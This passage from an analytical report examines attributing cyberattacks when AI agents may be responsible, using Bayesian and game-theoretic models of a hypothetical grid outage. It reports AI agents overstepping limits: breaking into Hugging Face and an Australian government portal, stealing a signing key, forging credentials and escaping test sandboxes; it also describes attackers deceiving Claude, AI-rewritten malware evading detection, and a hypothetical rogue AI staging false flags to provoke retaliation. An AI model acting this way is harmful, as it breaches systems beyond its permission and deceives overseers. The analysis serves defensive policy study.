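The first step is to preserve the evidence, which conflicts with restoring service quickly. The fastest way to restore several hundred machines is to wipe and reinstall them, but that destroys the evidence. The engineers can restore most of the machines and set a few aside, first copying the memory of those few because its contents are lost when the power goes off. They also need to save network logs before newer entries overwrite them, and to record who has handled each copy, or the neighbour will later have grounds to dismiss the evidence.

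Preserving evidence helped OpenAI in July 2026. Its AI agents had been keeping stolen material in an outside user's account, and the company's responders preserved the files while removing them from public view. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face, which connected OpenAI's investigation to one that Hugging Face had already begun.

Hugging Face's problem was instead the volume of evidence, as its log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents helped its staff reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. The staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. The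 company now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Running it in-house also keeps the evidence, and any passwords in it, away from outsiders.

Investigators then compare the attacker's code and infrastructure with those in earlier cases, looking for traces called *indicators of compromise*. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, a victim who finds a known campaign's tools coming from the same attacking computers can infer that the campaign reached them too. This works well for linking incidents but less well for naming a culprit, because tools and computers change hands.

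AI has further weakened the evidence used to identify attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so its code may no longer match samples from earlier cases. In another case, criminals stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so anyone who traced those attacks to the key's owner would have found a victim.

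Asking who benefits from an attack is better for adding suspects than for eliminating them. A neighbouring country gains when its rival is weakened, but so does anyone who wants the two countries to quarrel. Investigators can learn a little more by also asking who benefits from the traces the attack left. A government that wanted to keep its role secret had good reason not to leave traces pointing to itself, although careless operators often do.

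Evidence from outside the damaged network may include intercepted messages, informants, payment records and what cloud companies know about the accounts involved. These sources add most when they are independent. If five security firms examine the same file and all name the neighbour, the ministers have closer to one piece of evidence than five, because a single false clue planted in that file could have misled every firm.

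Finally, the investigators should state their confidence separately for each part of the finding. They might be almost certain that the program passed through a server in the neighbour's capital, fairly confident that it belonged to the neighbour's defender, and unable to say whether anyone ordered the attack. A phrase like "high confidence" hides these differences. Anthropic used it in 2025 when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the espionage campaign, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recounts, but its full report doesn't explain why it thought the hackers worked for China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise and had left outsiders little to check. Anthropic may well be right, and it may have had sources to protect. But if the ministers accused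 their neighbour with as little published evidence, the neighbour could deny it, and the ministers' allies would have to take the accusation on trust.

### When the first suspect was wrong

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that Iraq might be responsible. Investigators on the case, known as Solar Sunrise, traced the connections back from one computer to the next. By the end of the month, the FBI had searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Israeli police arrested their mentor, eighteen-year-old Ehud Tenenbaum, in March. The timing of the break-ins and the route through the Emirates had been enough to make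 Iraq a suspect, even though nobody had tried to frame it.

The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics disguised their identity. On 9 February, as the opening ceremony began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Wi-Fi, the official website and ticket printing. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Some analysts saw similarities to Chinese groups. By 24 February, American officials had told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean.

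In March 2018, researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that the best evidence linking the Winter Olympics malware to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, was forged. Data in the malware about how it was built exactly matched a Lazarus program but didn't fit the rest of the malware. The forgers had copied one feature that analysts were known to check and left everything around it unchanged. The United States charged six Russian officers in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack on the opening ceremony. Investigators at a power company could use Kaspersky's test to check whether a clue implicating a neighbour fits the rest of the program.

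That test would not have been enough against Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, because in its case the clues were genuine. In 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre connected Turla with two spying tools called Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019 the centre and the US National Security Agency updated this finding in a joint advisory, reporting that the tools had very probably come from Iranian hackers. Turla had acquired them, taken over some of the Iranians' infrastructure, and used it against victims in many countries, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge.

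The order of events on the victims' machines revealed Turla's involvement. Some of the spying software had arrived from an address associated with the Iranians and later taken instructions from Turla's computers. A victim who compared only code and servers might have blamed Iran. The case is the closest precedent for a hijacked defender, and it suggests that the ministers should seek a full timeline of the outage before accepting even a good match.

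### Tracing intrusions by AI systems

Anthropic had an advantage over the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model, Claude, and it could see their requests. It detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. They had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. At its peak, the attackers' system made several requests a second for long stretches, which convinced Anthropic that no person could be typing them. The attackers relied mostly on freely available tools, so victims could have learned little about who they were from the software used against them. Anthropic published its findings in November but gave no date for the first intrusion, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

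It took two companies to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, partly through a third party's application. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack. It did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. It was right about the autonomous system, but it assumed an attacker was behind it. Neither suggestion covered the actual cause, which was a developer testing its own model with reduced safeguards.

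OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's report dates that contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside its own network, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

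If asked on 17 July whether its systems were responsible, OpenAI could have said no in good faith. It had received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The neighbour's denial on the morning of the outage may also be sincere but mistaken.

Australia needed OpenAI to tell it about an intrusion by one of OpenAI's own agents. Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. The Australian prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). When the Australian Signals Directorate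 published its notice about the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 July, nobody had yet told Australia that an agent from the same company had been inside one of its own systems five weeks earlier.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show that the explanation was slow to reach the government and the public. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that this review followed the Hugging Face incident, so without that incident the Australian one might have stayed hidden. OpenAI waited until 10 September to report it because it wanted to give a full account, and then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed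 the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent, and the prime minister told the public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By 2 October it had disclosed an intrusion at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

| Case | Intrusion | Time to explanation | Who knew the cause first |
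|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Start unpublished; detected mid-September 2025 | Ten days of investigation after detection; public in November | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 9 days from the first break-in | OpenAI, on comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| Services Australia | 19 June 2026 | At most 54 days for OpenAI; 83 days until it emailed the victim | OpenAI |

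In each case the company that ran or supplied the model could explain the intrusion because it had records of what the model had done. A rogue AI running on stolen computers would have no such company, so identifying it would probably take longer than it did in these cases. The developer that trained it might recognise its habits, and cloud companies might notice the computers it was using, but neither would have a log of its instructions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting in July 2025, before these incidents, at which some fifty experts thought that even short periods of autonomous operation might create new problems of attribution.

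Investigators should also distinguish an AI's maker from whoever is running it. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests run by other organisations, including the British government's AI Security Institute. If a model had damaged a foreign network during a test run by the institute, the traces could have led investigators to an American company even though a British agency was partly responsible.

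### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Names, the language of comments in the code, working hours and well-known tools are the easiest clues to imitate, because anyone who has read earlier investigations knows what analysts look for. A disguise may also arise without a plan. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that a defender AI could learn by trial and error to present its network as belonging to the Red Cross, if it found that attackers tended to leave the Red Cross alone. They report no experiment in which this happened. They think the law of war's ban on misusing the Red Cross emblem would apply whether or not the operators intended or foresaw the misuse.

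If Kwik and Wiese are right, a false identity is weak evidence of a false flag, because a neighbour's defensive AI might have posed as another country's to protect itself, without its owners knowing. They suggest training such systems with explicit limits on whom they may imitate. They also favour digital emblems backed by certificates, which the Red Cross has developed and tested at an exercise run by a NATO centre.

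Certificates and digital signatures are much harder to imitate than a name or a style, but they prove only that someone had the key. In July, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the company's software accepted. Some days later, agents running a different model found the key material and forging code the earlier ones had left behind, and got back in. An investigator who saw matching keys and code might reasonably have concluded that one intruder had returned.

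Records are even harder to fake when they are held by several parties who have no reason to coordinate. The link between OpenAI and Hugging Face rested on credentials, a server name and an outside account that turned up in both companies' investigations. Someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to know those details and plant them consistently in two places. Records made before the incident are also valuable, because a forger starting in January can't easily alter a backup that a third company took in November. For the outage, the investigators might ask internet providers in a neutral country for old traffic records and check whether they match the evidence on the damaged machines.

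A confession is useful, but whoever makes it may benefit from it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure suited a company trying to raise money, since investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Hugging Face, however, had evidence that matched OpenAI's account. A hostile group that falsely claimed responsibility for the blackout to look formidable would have no such independent support.

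### How much a telltale marker should count

Suppose the program from the outage contains a marker typical of the neighbour's defender, such as an unusual way of naming files. Before considering the marker, the investigators put the chance that the neighbour's system was responsible at 30%, a rogue AI at 10% and everyone else at 60%. The marker would appear 50% of the time if the neighbour's system did it and 2% of the time if anyone in the last group did. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative.

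To apply Bayes' rule, the investigators multiply each suspect's starting probability by the chance of seeing the marker if that suspect were responsible, then divide each product by the sum of the products. If a rogue AI would leave the marker only 2% of the time, the products are 0.150 for the neighbour, 0.002 for a rogue AI and 0.012 for the others. The sum is 0.164, and the neighbour's share of it is 91%. If a rogue AI would plant the marker 80% of the time, its product rises to 0.080 and the sum to 0.242, so the neighbour's share falls to 62%.

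| Suspect | Before the marker | After it, if a rogue AI leaves it 2% of the time | After it, if a rogue AI plants it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's system | 30% | 91% | 62% |
| A rogue AI | 10% | 1% | 33% |
| Someone else | 60% | 7% | 5% |

The investigators would also get 91% if they left the rogue AI off their list and divided its 10% among the other suspects. Including the AI therefore doesn't change the neighbour's share unless the investigators also allow that it might imitate someone.

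The starting probabilities matter just as much. Even if a rogue AI were certain to plant the marker, the probability that the neighbour was responsible would still be 57%, because the investigators thought a rogue AI unlikely to begin with. If they had started the rogue AI at 30% and everyone else at 40%, with an 80% chance that a rogue AI would plant the marker, the neighbour's probability would be 38%. Nobody has good data for choosing between those starting points. The 2% chance that someone else would plant the marker may also be too low, since the forgers at the Olympics worked for a government. Raising it to 10% would lower the neighbour's probability from 62% to 52%.

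These percentages concern only whose system did the damage. If the investigators think it equally likely that the neighbour's government did or didn't order the act, the marker doesn't help them decide, since it would appear either way. The chance of a deliberate attack by that government is then half the neighbour's share, which is 46% where the share is 91% and 31% where it is 62%.

A clue that is harder to fake can overturn the result. Suppose a cloud company's records show that the program took its instructions from stolen accounts. This would happen 10% of the time if the neighbour's system was responsible and 60% of the time if anyone else was. The probability that the neighbour's system was responsible then falls from 62% to 21%, and the probability that the rogue AI was responsible rises to 68%. The calculation assumes that whoever planted the marker couldn't also tamper with the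 records.

Finding the marker may take an afternoon, but the records may take weeks to arrive. In the meantime, the ministers have the 62% figure, and whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

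## Deciding whether to retaliate, and how long to wait

By the first evening, the ministers have two estimates of the probability that the neighbour's system caused the outage. It is 91% if the investigators assume that a rogue AI would seldom imitate that system, and 62% if they assume that it usually would. Whether either figure justifies retaliation depends on how much good it would do to punish the right party and how much harm it would do to punish the wrong one.

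### How sure the ministers need to be

Let *B* be the benefit of punishing a guilty neighbour and *C* the cost of punishing an innocent one, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability of guilt is *q*, retaliation has an expected value of *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, which is positive only if

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 1 and *C* is 3, the threshold is 75%. At 91%, retaliation has an expected value of 0.64, so the ministers should go ahead. At 62%, the value is −0.52, so they should hold back. This threshold is separate from the limit of one half in the game between two defenders, which applied to the probability that the neighbour would strike next.

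*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that retaliation can interrupt an ongoing attack, discourage later ones or satisfy a wish for revenge. But an innocent neighbour may hit back, and will probably refuse to help find the real culprit. If that culprit is a rogue AI that staged the outage to start a quarrel, *C* also includes whatever the AI gains from it. That is a reason to set *C* well above *B*, but nobody can measure either, and the threshold depends heavily on both. If *C* were equal to *B*, the threshold would be 50% and the ministers would retaliate on either estimate, whereas if *C* were twelve times *B*, it would be 92% and they would retaliate on neither.

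The ministers also have to decide whether to hold the neighbour responsible for everything its defender does or only for attacks its government ordered. Both estimates give the probability that the neighbour's system did the damage. Assuming even odds that the government ordered any damage its system did, the probability of a deliberate attack is 46% in one case and 31% in the other, well short of 75%. A government that punishes only deliberate attacks should therefore hold back in both cases. Under the harsher policy, it can act on the 91% estimate. The calculations below assume the harsher policy.

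Milder responses need less certainty. Cutting off network traffic from the neighbour for a week might bring a benefit of 0.3 if the neighbour is guilty and cause a harm of 0.2 if it isn't, in which case a 40% probability of guilt is enough. Ministers who can't justify a counterattack at 62% may still be able to justify cutting off traffic.

### What a day's delay is worth

Suppose a cloud company promises to say by tomorrow whether the program took its orders from an address that the neighbour's defender normally uses. The company will find such a link with probability 0.9 if the neighbour is guilty and 0.3 if the neighbour is innocent, because somebody else may have used the address. A link would raise the ministers' estimate from 62% to 83%, which is enough for retaliation, and the lack of one would lower it to 19%.

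There is a 0.558 chance (0.62 × 0.9) that the neighbour is guilty and the link turns up, and a 0.114 chance (0.38 × 0.3) that the neighbour is innocent and the link turns up anyway. Ministers who retaliate only if they get the link can therefore expect an average payoff of 0.558 × 1 − 0.114 × 3, or about 0.22. Their best option tonight is not to retaliate, which is worth 0, so waiting is worth about 0.22 before accounting for any harm from the delay. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

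| Probability of guilt tonight | Best decision tonight | Decision with tomorrow's evidence | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 91% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 97% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

Waiting is worth most at the threshold. Below 50% or above about 95%, waiting is pointless because the company's answer could not change the decision. At 91%, a day's delay is still worth 0.10, because if the company found no link, the estimate would fall to 59% and the ministers would call off the attack.

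If the harm from delay exceeds 0.22, the ministers should decide tonight, and at 62% they should decide against retaliating. Keeping forces on alert for a day could do that much harm if the neighbour notices and begins its own preparations. Delay might also make retaliation less useful, for instance because the machines the ministers want to disable will have moved. Waiting is still worthwhile if retaliating tomorrow would bring at least 61% of the benefit of retaliating tonight.

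At 62%, the ministers should prefer striking tonight to waiting only if a guilty neighbour is about to do further harm of at least about 1.2 times *B* and nothing but a strike can stop it. Leaders in a crisis may easily convince themselves that the harm would be that large. But they could probably prevent it by disconnecting the substations from outside networks, which they can do without knowing who is guilty. Most of the dangers of delay are reasons to defend quickly and have little to do with retaliation.

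The figure of 0.22 also depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. If a rogue AI could make the link turn up more than about 49% of the time when the neighbour was innocent, finding it would no longer justify retaliation, and waiting for it would be useless. The ministers should wait for records that the AI is unlikely to have reached, even if other evidence would arrive sooner.

### The report about a Chinese ship

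Waiting before retaliating helps only if someone uses the time to check the evidence. In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to their sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

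The report was wrong. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into an AI chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other finding.

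Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). They called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war".

This was an error, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anybody planted false evidence or wanted the two countries to clash. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was working under direct human supervision. The case is still relevant to staged overreach, because a forgery would have to get past the same people, and nearly all of them missed this mistake. The report's professional appearance should not have made anyone more confident, since it would have looked just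 as professional whatever was in the hold.

The story rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate this case and a reported AI failure in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

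If CNN's sources are right, a simple check stopped the operation, and the ministers could require the same check before any retaliation. Someone who did not write the assessment goes back to the raw evidence and counts the independent sources that support the claim. The claim about the ship really had only one, a chatbot's answer, which had passed through AI twice. According to Schuler, the American military and intelligence agencies have no common standard for verifying AI-generated information, so catching the next error may again depend on someone choosing to check the evidence.

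### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

The calculations so far treat the outage as an isolated event. But other governments are watching how the ministers respond, and what they learn will affect who attacks next. Baliga and colleagues modeled this situation with one potential victim and several potential attackers.

At most one attacker at a time, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. An attacker gains *x* by attacking and loses 1 if the victim retaliates against it, and only the attacker knows its *x*. The victim can't see who acted, but it receives a noisy signal that represents everything it knows, such as which systems failed, where the servers were and how the code was written. Some signals are more likely with one culprit than another, and one indicates only that nothing seems to have happened. The victim gains *y* if it retaliates against the guilty party and loses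 1 − *y* if it retaliates against an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. This is the ministers' rule in different units, and their 75% threshold corresponds to a *y* of one quarter.

The victim can make three kinds of mistake. It may raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test. It may fail to detect an attack, as Iran's engineers did when they blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage while the Stuxnet worm disrupted their centrifuges for more than a year. Or it may blame the wrong party, as the Americans did in the Solar Sunrise case, when they went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

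The main result is that one attacker's aggression emboldens the others. Suppose a clue is four times as likely to appear if country B attacked as if country A did. If both attack equally often, a victim who sees the clue infers an 80% chance that B did it and retaliates. If A starts to attack twice as often, that chance falls to 67%, and the victim doesn't retaliate against B. B then has less reason to restrain itself. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always turned first on Russia and China, it would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

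This encouragement has a limit, because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. If A and B both double their attacks, the clue implicates B as strongly as before, and the victim retaliates again. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, whereas many models of crime waves have both a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium.

### Better attribution can backfire

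In the model, deterrence always improves when the victim raises fewer false alarms. It also improves when the victim detects more attacks, as long as it can name the attackers correctly or its ability to identify them stays the same. The victim can even benefit from missing an attack if it would otherwise notice the attack without being sure enough to punish anyone. Detecting such an attack deters nobody and makes the clues that point to other culprits less reliable.

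Detecting more attacks can do harm if the attackers are hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues show this with an invented example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates when it is more than 75% confident that it knows who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One signal it receives makes it 76% confident that Israel attacked, and another can only come from a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal. Israel attacks on four fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half.

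Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look Saudi. The chance that Saudi Arabia was responsible for an apparently Saudi attack is now only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia then begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that Israel was responsible for an apparently Israeli attack falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, even though it detects more attacks than before.

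A victim can also lose by seeking more certainty about a culprit it was already willing to punish. In another example, the United States retaliates fairly often when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks on a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, the United States begins to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less, so North Korea attacks on a third of its opportunities.

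The ministers could make the same mistake with the cloud company. Waiting is worth 0.22 once an outage has happened and nothing they do can change who caused it. If they make it a rule never to retaliate without a link, a hostile neighbour can attack whenever it expects to leave none. The extra evidence may still be worth having because it makes retaliation more accurate, and in the model the net effect can be positive or negative. Ministers should probably treat each kind of evidence as one possible way to reach 75%, without requiring any single kind.

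### Committing to a response in advance

A victim that decides whether to retaliate only after each attack ignores the deterrent effect of expected retaliation. Baliga and colleagues therefore consider a victim that can commit to a retaliation policy beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who depart from it. They find that every attacker then attacks less often or equally often, and that the victim retaliates more often after some signals.

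A victim that can commit to a policy in advance may retaliate less after some signals than one that can't. In one example, the victim may see a strong signal or a weak one, and the weak one is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. A victim that can't commit retaliates half the time after either signal, and its enemy attacks at every opportunity. If the victim commits to retaliating three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, attacks fall by half. With fewer attacks, the weak signal is more likely to be a false alarm, which is another reason to ignore it. The three researchers had already given the United States similar advice in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), recommending that it retaliate strongly when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

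They also advise threatening the adversaries who are most likely to change their behaviour in response, who may not be the most aggressive ones. They warn that a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because a victim who isn't sure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. This counts against cutting off the neighbour's traffic at 62%. If governments learn that they will lose a week of traffic when the culprit is in doubt, some will find that acceptable. The objection is weak if the victim would otherwise have done nothing, as the ministers would at 62%, and it doesn't apply to a rogue AI, which isn't harmed when the neighbour's traffic stops.

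A published commitment has another drawback. If the ministers announce which clues will lead to retaliation, they tell anyone forging evidence what to produce. They could instead announce the standard of proof and the likely response, but keep their tests secret. A hostile government would still know that a well-proven attack would have serious consequences.

### An attacker that threats cannot deter

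In the model, an attacker that gains more than 1 by attacking will attack whatever the victim threatens. A rogue AI may be such an attacker, because it may want the retaliation, which will fall on somebody else, and the ministers can't punish an AI they can't find. But it still affects everybody else's incentives, because its attacks make it easier for others to attack without being blamed.

Suppose the investigators can't tell a rogue AI's attacks from the neighbour's. With a threshold of 75%, the neighbour is safe from retaliation as long as it commits no more than three attacks for each one by the AI. If the AI stages two attacks in a year, a hostile neighbour can carry out six. This ratio equals *C*/*B*, so a guilty neighbour can hide more attacks when the ministers are more afraid of punishing an innocent one. Better evidence reduces this cover. For example, the cloud company's link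 is three times as likely to appear if the neighbour is guilty, so when it appears, the neighbour is safe only if it attacks no more often than the AI does.

The neighbour can therefore offer a new excuse, that a rogue AI did it. This claim proves almost nothing, since guilty and innocent governments would both make it. The excuse works because an AI could have planted the marker. That possibility lowers the ministers' estimate from 91% to 62%, taking it below the threshold.

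Governments have benefited from similar doubts before. After the Titan Rain intrusions into American computer systems in the early 2000s, experts suspected the Chinese government. But Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the culprits could have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country that wanted China to be blamed. Baliga and colleagues describe the United States as highly reluctant to retaliate, and think fear of a false flag was a key reason. The excuse that a rogue AI was responsible has become easier to believe in 2026. Biddle reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed break-ins by their systems during tests.

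One way to remove the excuse is to hold each government responsible for every cyberattack that comes from its territory, whoever ordered it. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed this in their book *Cyber War* (2010). Baliga and colleagues object that the location of a server is weak evidence, so the rule would lead to retaliation against innocent countries. The rule would be even worse with a rogue AI at large, because if the AI could choose which country to attack from, it could decide whom the victim punished.

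The ministers might do better to accept the excuse only from a government that opens its defender's records and joins the search for the AI. An innocent neighbour would give up some secrecy but gain a partner, while a guilty one would have to forge records that agree with evidence it hasn't seen. The penalty for refusing could be mild, such as the week without network traffic, so the ministers would not need to be 75% sure before imposing it. However, an innocent government may also refuse if its records would reveal weaknesses in its defences to a rival.

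A hostile neighbour that uses the AI as cover for its own attacks also takes a risk. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A government whose defender often crosses borders and leaves distinctive traces is therefore the most useful to frame. Each attack the neighbour gets away with makes it a more believable suspect for later attacks, including those it had nothing to do with.

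### Whether states hold back in practice

States have often shown restraint after cyberattacks. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) found 110 publicly reported cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, 2019) examined 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and found that most drew no cyber response within a year. The responses that did come were mostly of low severity, such as defacing a website.

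The study leaves out operations that nobody made public, which is a serious gap because a victim that retaliates in secret looks like one that held back. It also leaves out other kinds of response, such as sanctions or criminal charges. Many of the operations it covers were espionage, which states expect from each other, and a blackout in 300,000 homes is much worse than a typical operation in the study.

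Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) tested the question of severity in an experiment, reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. They asked members of the American public to read about an attack on the United States and say how the country should respond. They varied the means of attack between respondents to compare a cyberattack with a conventional or nuclear one that had similar effects. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. If that holds in a real crisis, the ministers are under less public pressure on the first evening than they may imagine, and waiting a day will do them less political harm. But the respondents were not officials, and they were reading about a blackout or an explosion, not living through one.

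In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Baliga and colleagues describe this as apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat directly with military force. Israel and Hamas were already fighting, so the case is weak evidence of how two governments at peace would act.

Such restraint might not survive the use of fast AI defenders. Part of it probably came from doubt about who was responsible. If AI systems produce a confident answer within minutes, that doubt may disappear before anyone has tested the answer, as it nearly did with the Chinese ship. Part of it also came from having time. Valeriano and Jensen allowed a year for a response, and the officials in their cases could usually consult lawyers, allies and the other government before deciding. Ministers who keep the decision for themselves can still do this, but two defender AIs allowed to respond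 without approval would show only the restraint their owners had built into them.

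## Limiting automatic responses between defenders

On the first evening, the ministers could choose to wait only because their own defender AI had not yet struck back. If they had allowed it the previous autumn to answer attacks on the power grid without asking anyone, it might already have exchanged hundreds of attacks with the neighbour's defender by noon.

### How one staged act leads to another

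A rogue AI breaks into a power company's network through a server in a neighbouring country and deletes files. The home country's defender traces the connection to that server, breaks in and wipes it. It cannot know that the server also stores appointments for a group of clinics. The neighbour's defender records a foreign program breaking into a medical network and destroying data. It correctly classifies this as an attack by the country next door and disables the machines the program came from. The home defender then records a second attack from the neighbour, which its owners will probably take as confirmation that the neighbour was also behind the first.

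Only the first act involved deception, and the rogue AI doesn't have to do anything after it. An official who checks the latest attack will find that the rival really did carry it out. Baptista and Chen (2026) report the same worry about Washington and Beijing in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, and Xiao (2026) gives a similar warning in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

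Concern about automatic retaliation predates today's AI. In 2014 Edward Snowden told Wired that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could block cyberattacks and also retaliate without human involvement. He objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital.

Such an exchange grows or fades depending on how large each response is compared with the act that provoked it. If each response is *r* times as large, measured by, say, the number of machines disabled, a staged act of size 1 leads to responses of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. When *r* is below 1, these add up to *r*/(1 − *r*), so at *r* = 0.8 they total 4 and the exchange dies out. At *r* = 1.1, the tenth response is 2.6 times the size of the staged act, and the responses are still growing.

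| Ratio | Tenth response | First ten responses together | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 17.5 | No limit |

A ratio just below 1 is still risky, since 0.95 leads to almost five times as much damage as 0.8. A low ratio also doesn't protect against a rogue AI that repeats itself. If the AI stages a new act of size 1 in every round, then at a ratio of 0.8 the responses build up to a total size of about 4 per round and stay there until the AI stops. Above 1, the responses would keep growing until the defenders ran out of machines to attack.

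Whether anyone can step in depends on how long each response takes, which the ratio doesn't measure. Ten responses take five minutes at 30 seconds each, but if each takes a day, the ministers have more than a week to call a halt.

### What raises or lowers the ratio

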